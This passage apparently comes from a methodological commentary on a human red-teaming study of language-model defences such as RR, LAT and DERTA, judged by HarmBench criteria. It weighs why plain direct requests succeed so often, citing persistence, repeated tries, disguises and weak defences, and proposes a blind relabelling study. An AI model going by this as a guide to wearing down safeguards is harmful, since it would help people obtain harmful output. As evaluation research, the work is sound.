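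Mild behaviours plausibly contribute to the direct-request result, but their effect is harder to measure. Misinformation and harassment make up 75 of the 240 behaviours, or 31%. An observer who thinks a slanted article is harmless might call the success label wrong. The label is right by the HarmBench criteria, because the reviewer judges whether the model carried out the behaviour. HarmBench had already classified the behaviour as harmful, so the observer's disagreement is with the test set.

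Imprecise tactic labels could explain much of the remainder. If users got the model to comply through persistence or argument in many of the conversations labelled "Direct Request", the result would be much less surprising, even if every success were real.

Loose tactic labels and repeated tries probably explain more than false successes do. Both apply to all four defences, and together they fit the red-teamers' comments and the high share of conversations with more than one turn. False successes could fully account for a category of 10% only if they made up at least a tenth of all successes and all fell on direct requests. They quite likely account for a smaller part of it, particularly on RR. The explanations overlap, because all of them can apply to a mild request made five times to a weak defence.

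### A relabelling study

Li and colleagues do not report agreement between human labellers or break down failures by tactic. None of the four human reviews that Wang and colleagues reprint includes a request for a second set of success labels, but the review by ChatGPT 5.1 suggests relabelling a subset with a different classifier, two human annotators, or both. It also suggests reporting how often the reviewers and GPT-4o agree on a random subset. Two independent human labels would be the more useful addition, because the acceptance rates already give some idea of how often GPT-4o agreed with people.

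A study to settle the matter could include every success labelled "Direct Request", perhaps 70 conversations, and about 140 successes with other tactics, drawn at random from each defence. It would also include the 68 or so that GPT-4o rejected and 100 attempts that red-teamers rated as failed or partial. These last 100 are needed to find successes the red-teamers missed, and they would keep labellers from assuming that every conversation worked.

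Two people who had not worked on the original study would label each conversation independently. They would see the behaviour, the full conversation and a written criterion, but not any earlier verdict, the tactic label or the name of the defence. The criterion would need to specify in advance how to label garbled, cut-off and partly complete answers. A third person would resolve disagreements and also check a random sample of the cases where the first two agreed. Specialists would read the replies on chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and record separately whether the content was correct.

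Two other people would label the tactics from the red-teamer's messages alone, so that the outcome could not influence them. They would mark whether the message that worked was plain, whether an earlier one used a disguise or a story, and how many refusals came before it. They should also label any discarded branches of the conversations that Scale AI kept.

Giving each of about 380 conversations two success labels would take roughly 63 hours at five minutes per label. This is modest compared with the successful attacks alone, which took about 172 hours by the published averages.

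The researchers could distinguish between the explanations fairly well by also sending the unchanged behaviour texts to each defended model, once and then repeatedly.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| False successes | Labellers reject many more direct-request successes than other successes |
| Loose tactic labels | The successes stand, but many conversations contain a disguise, a story or sustained argument |
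| Retries and earlier turns | The successes stand, but few came from the first message, and the unchanged text rarely works on one try |
| Mild behaviours | The successes stand and are mostly misinformation or harassment |
| Weak defences | The unchanged text often works on the first try |

Seventy direct requests are enough to distinguish a small share of false successes from a large one. If labellers rejected three of them, the 95% interval for the false share would run from about 1% to 12%, well short of half. The sample would be much less informative for a single defence. If RR had six direct-request successes and labellers rejected two, the interval would run from about 10% to 70%. A conclusion about RR would need new attempts, with red-teamers assigned at random to ask plainly or to use another tactic.

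Only Scale AI, or researchers it gives access to, can relabel the original replies, because Li and colleagues released just the prompts. Other researchers could resend the single-message direct requests to RR, LAT and DERTA, which are openly available, using the temperature recorded for each conversation, and label the new replies. At a temperature of zero, these should be close to the originals. Longer conversations are harder to replay, because the red-teamer's later messages respond to answers that the model may not give again.
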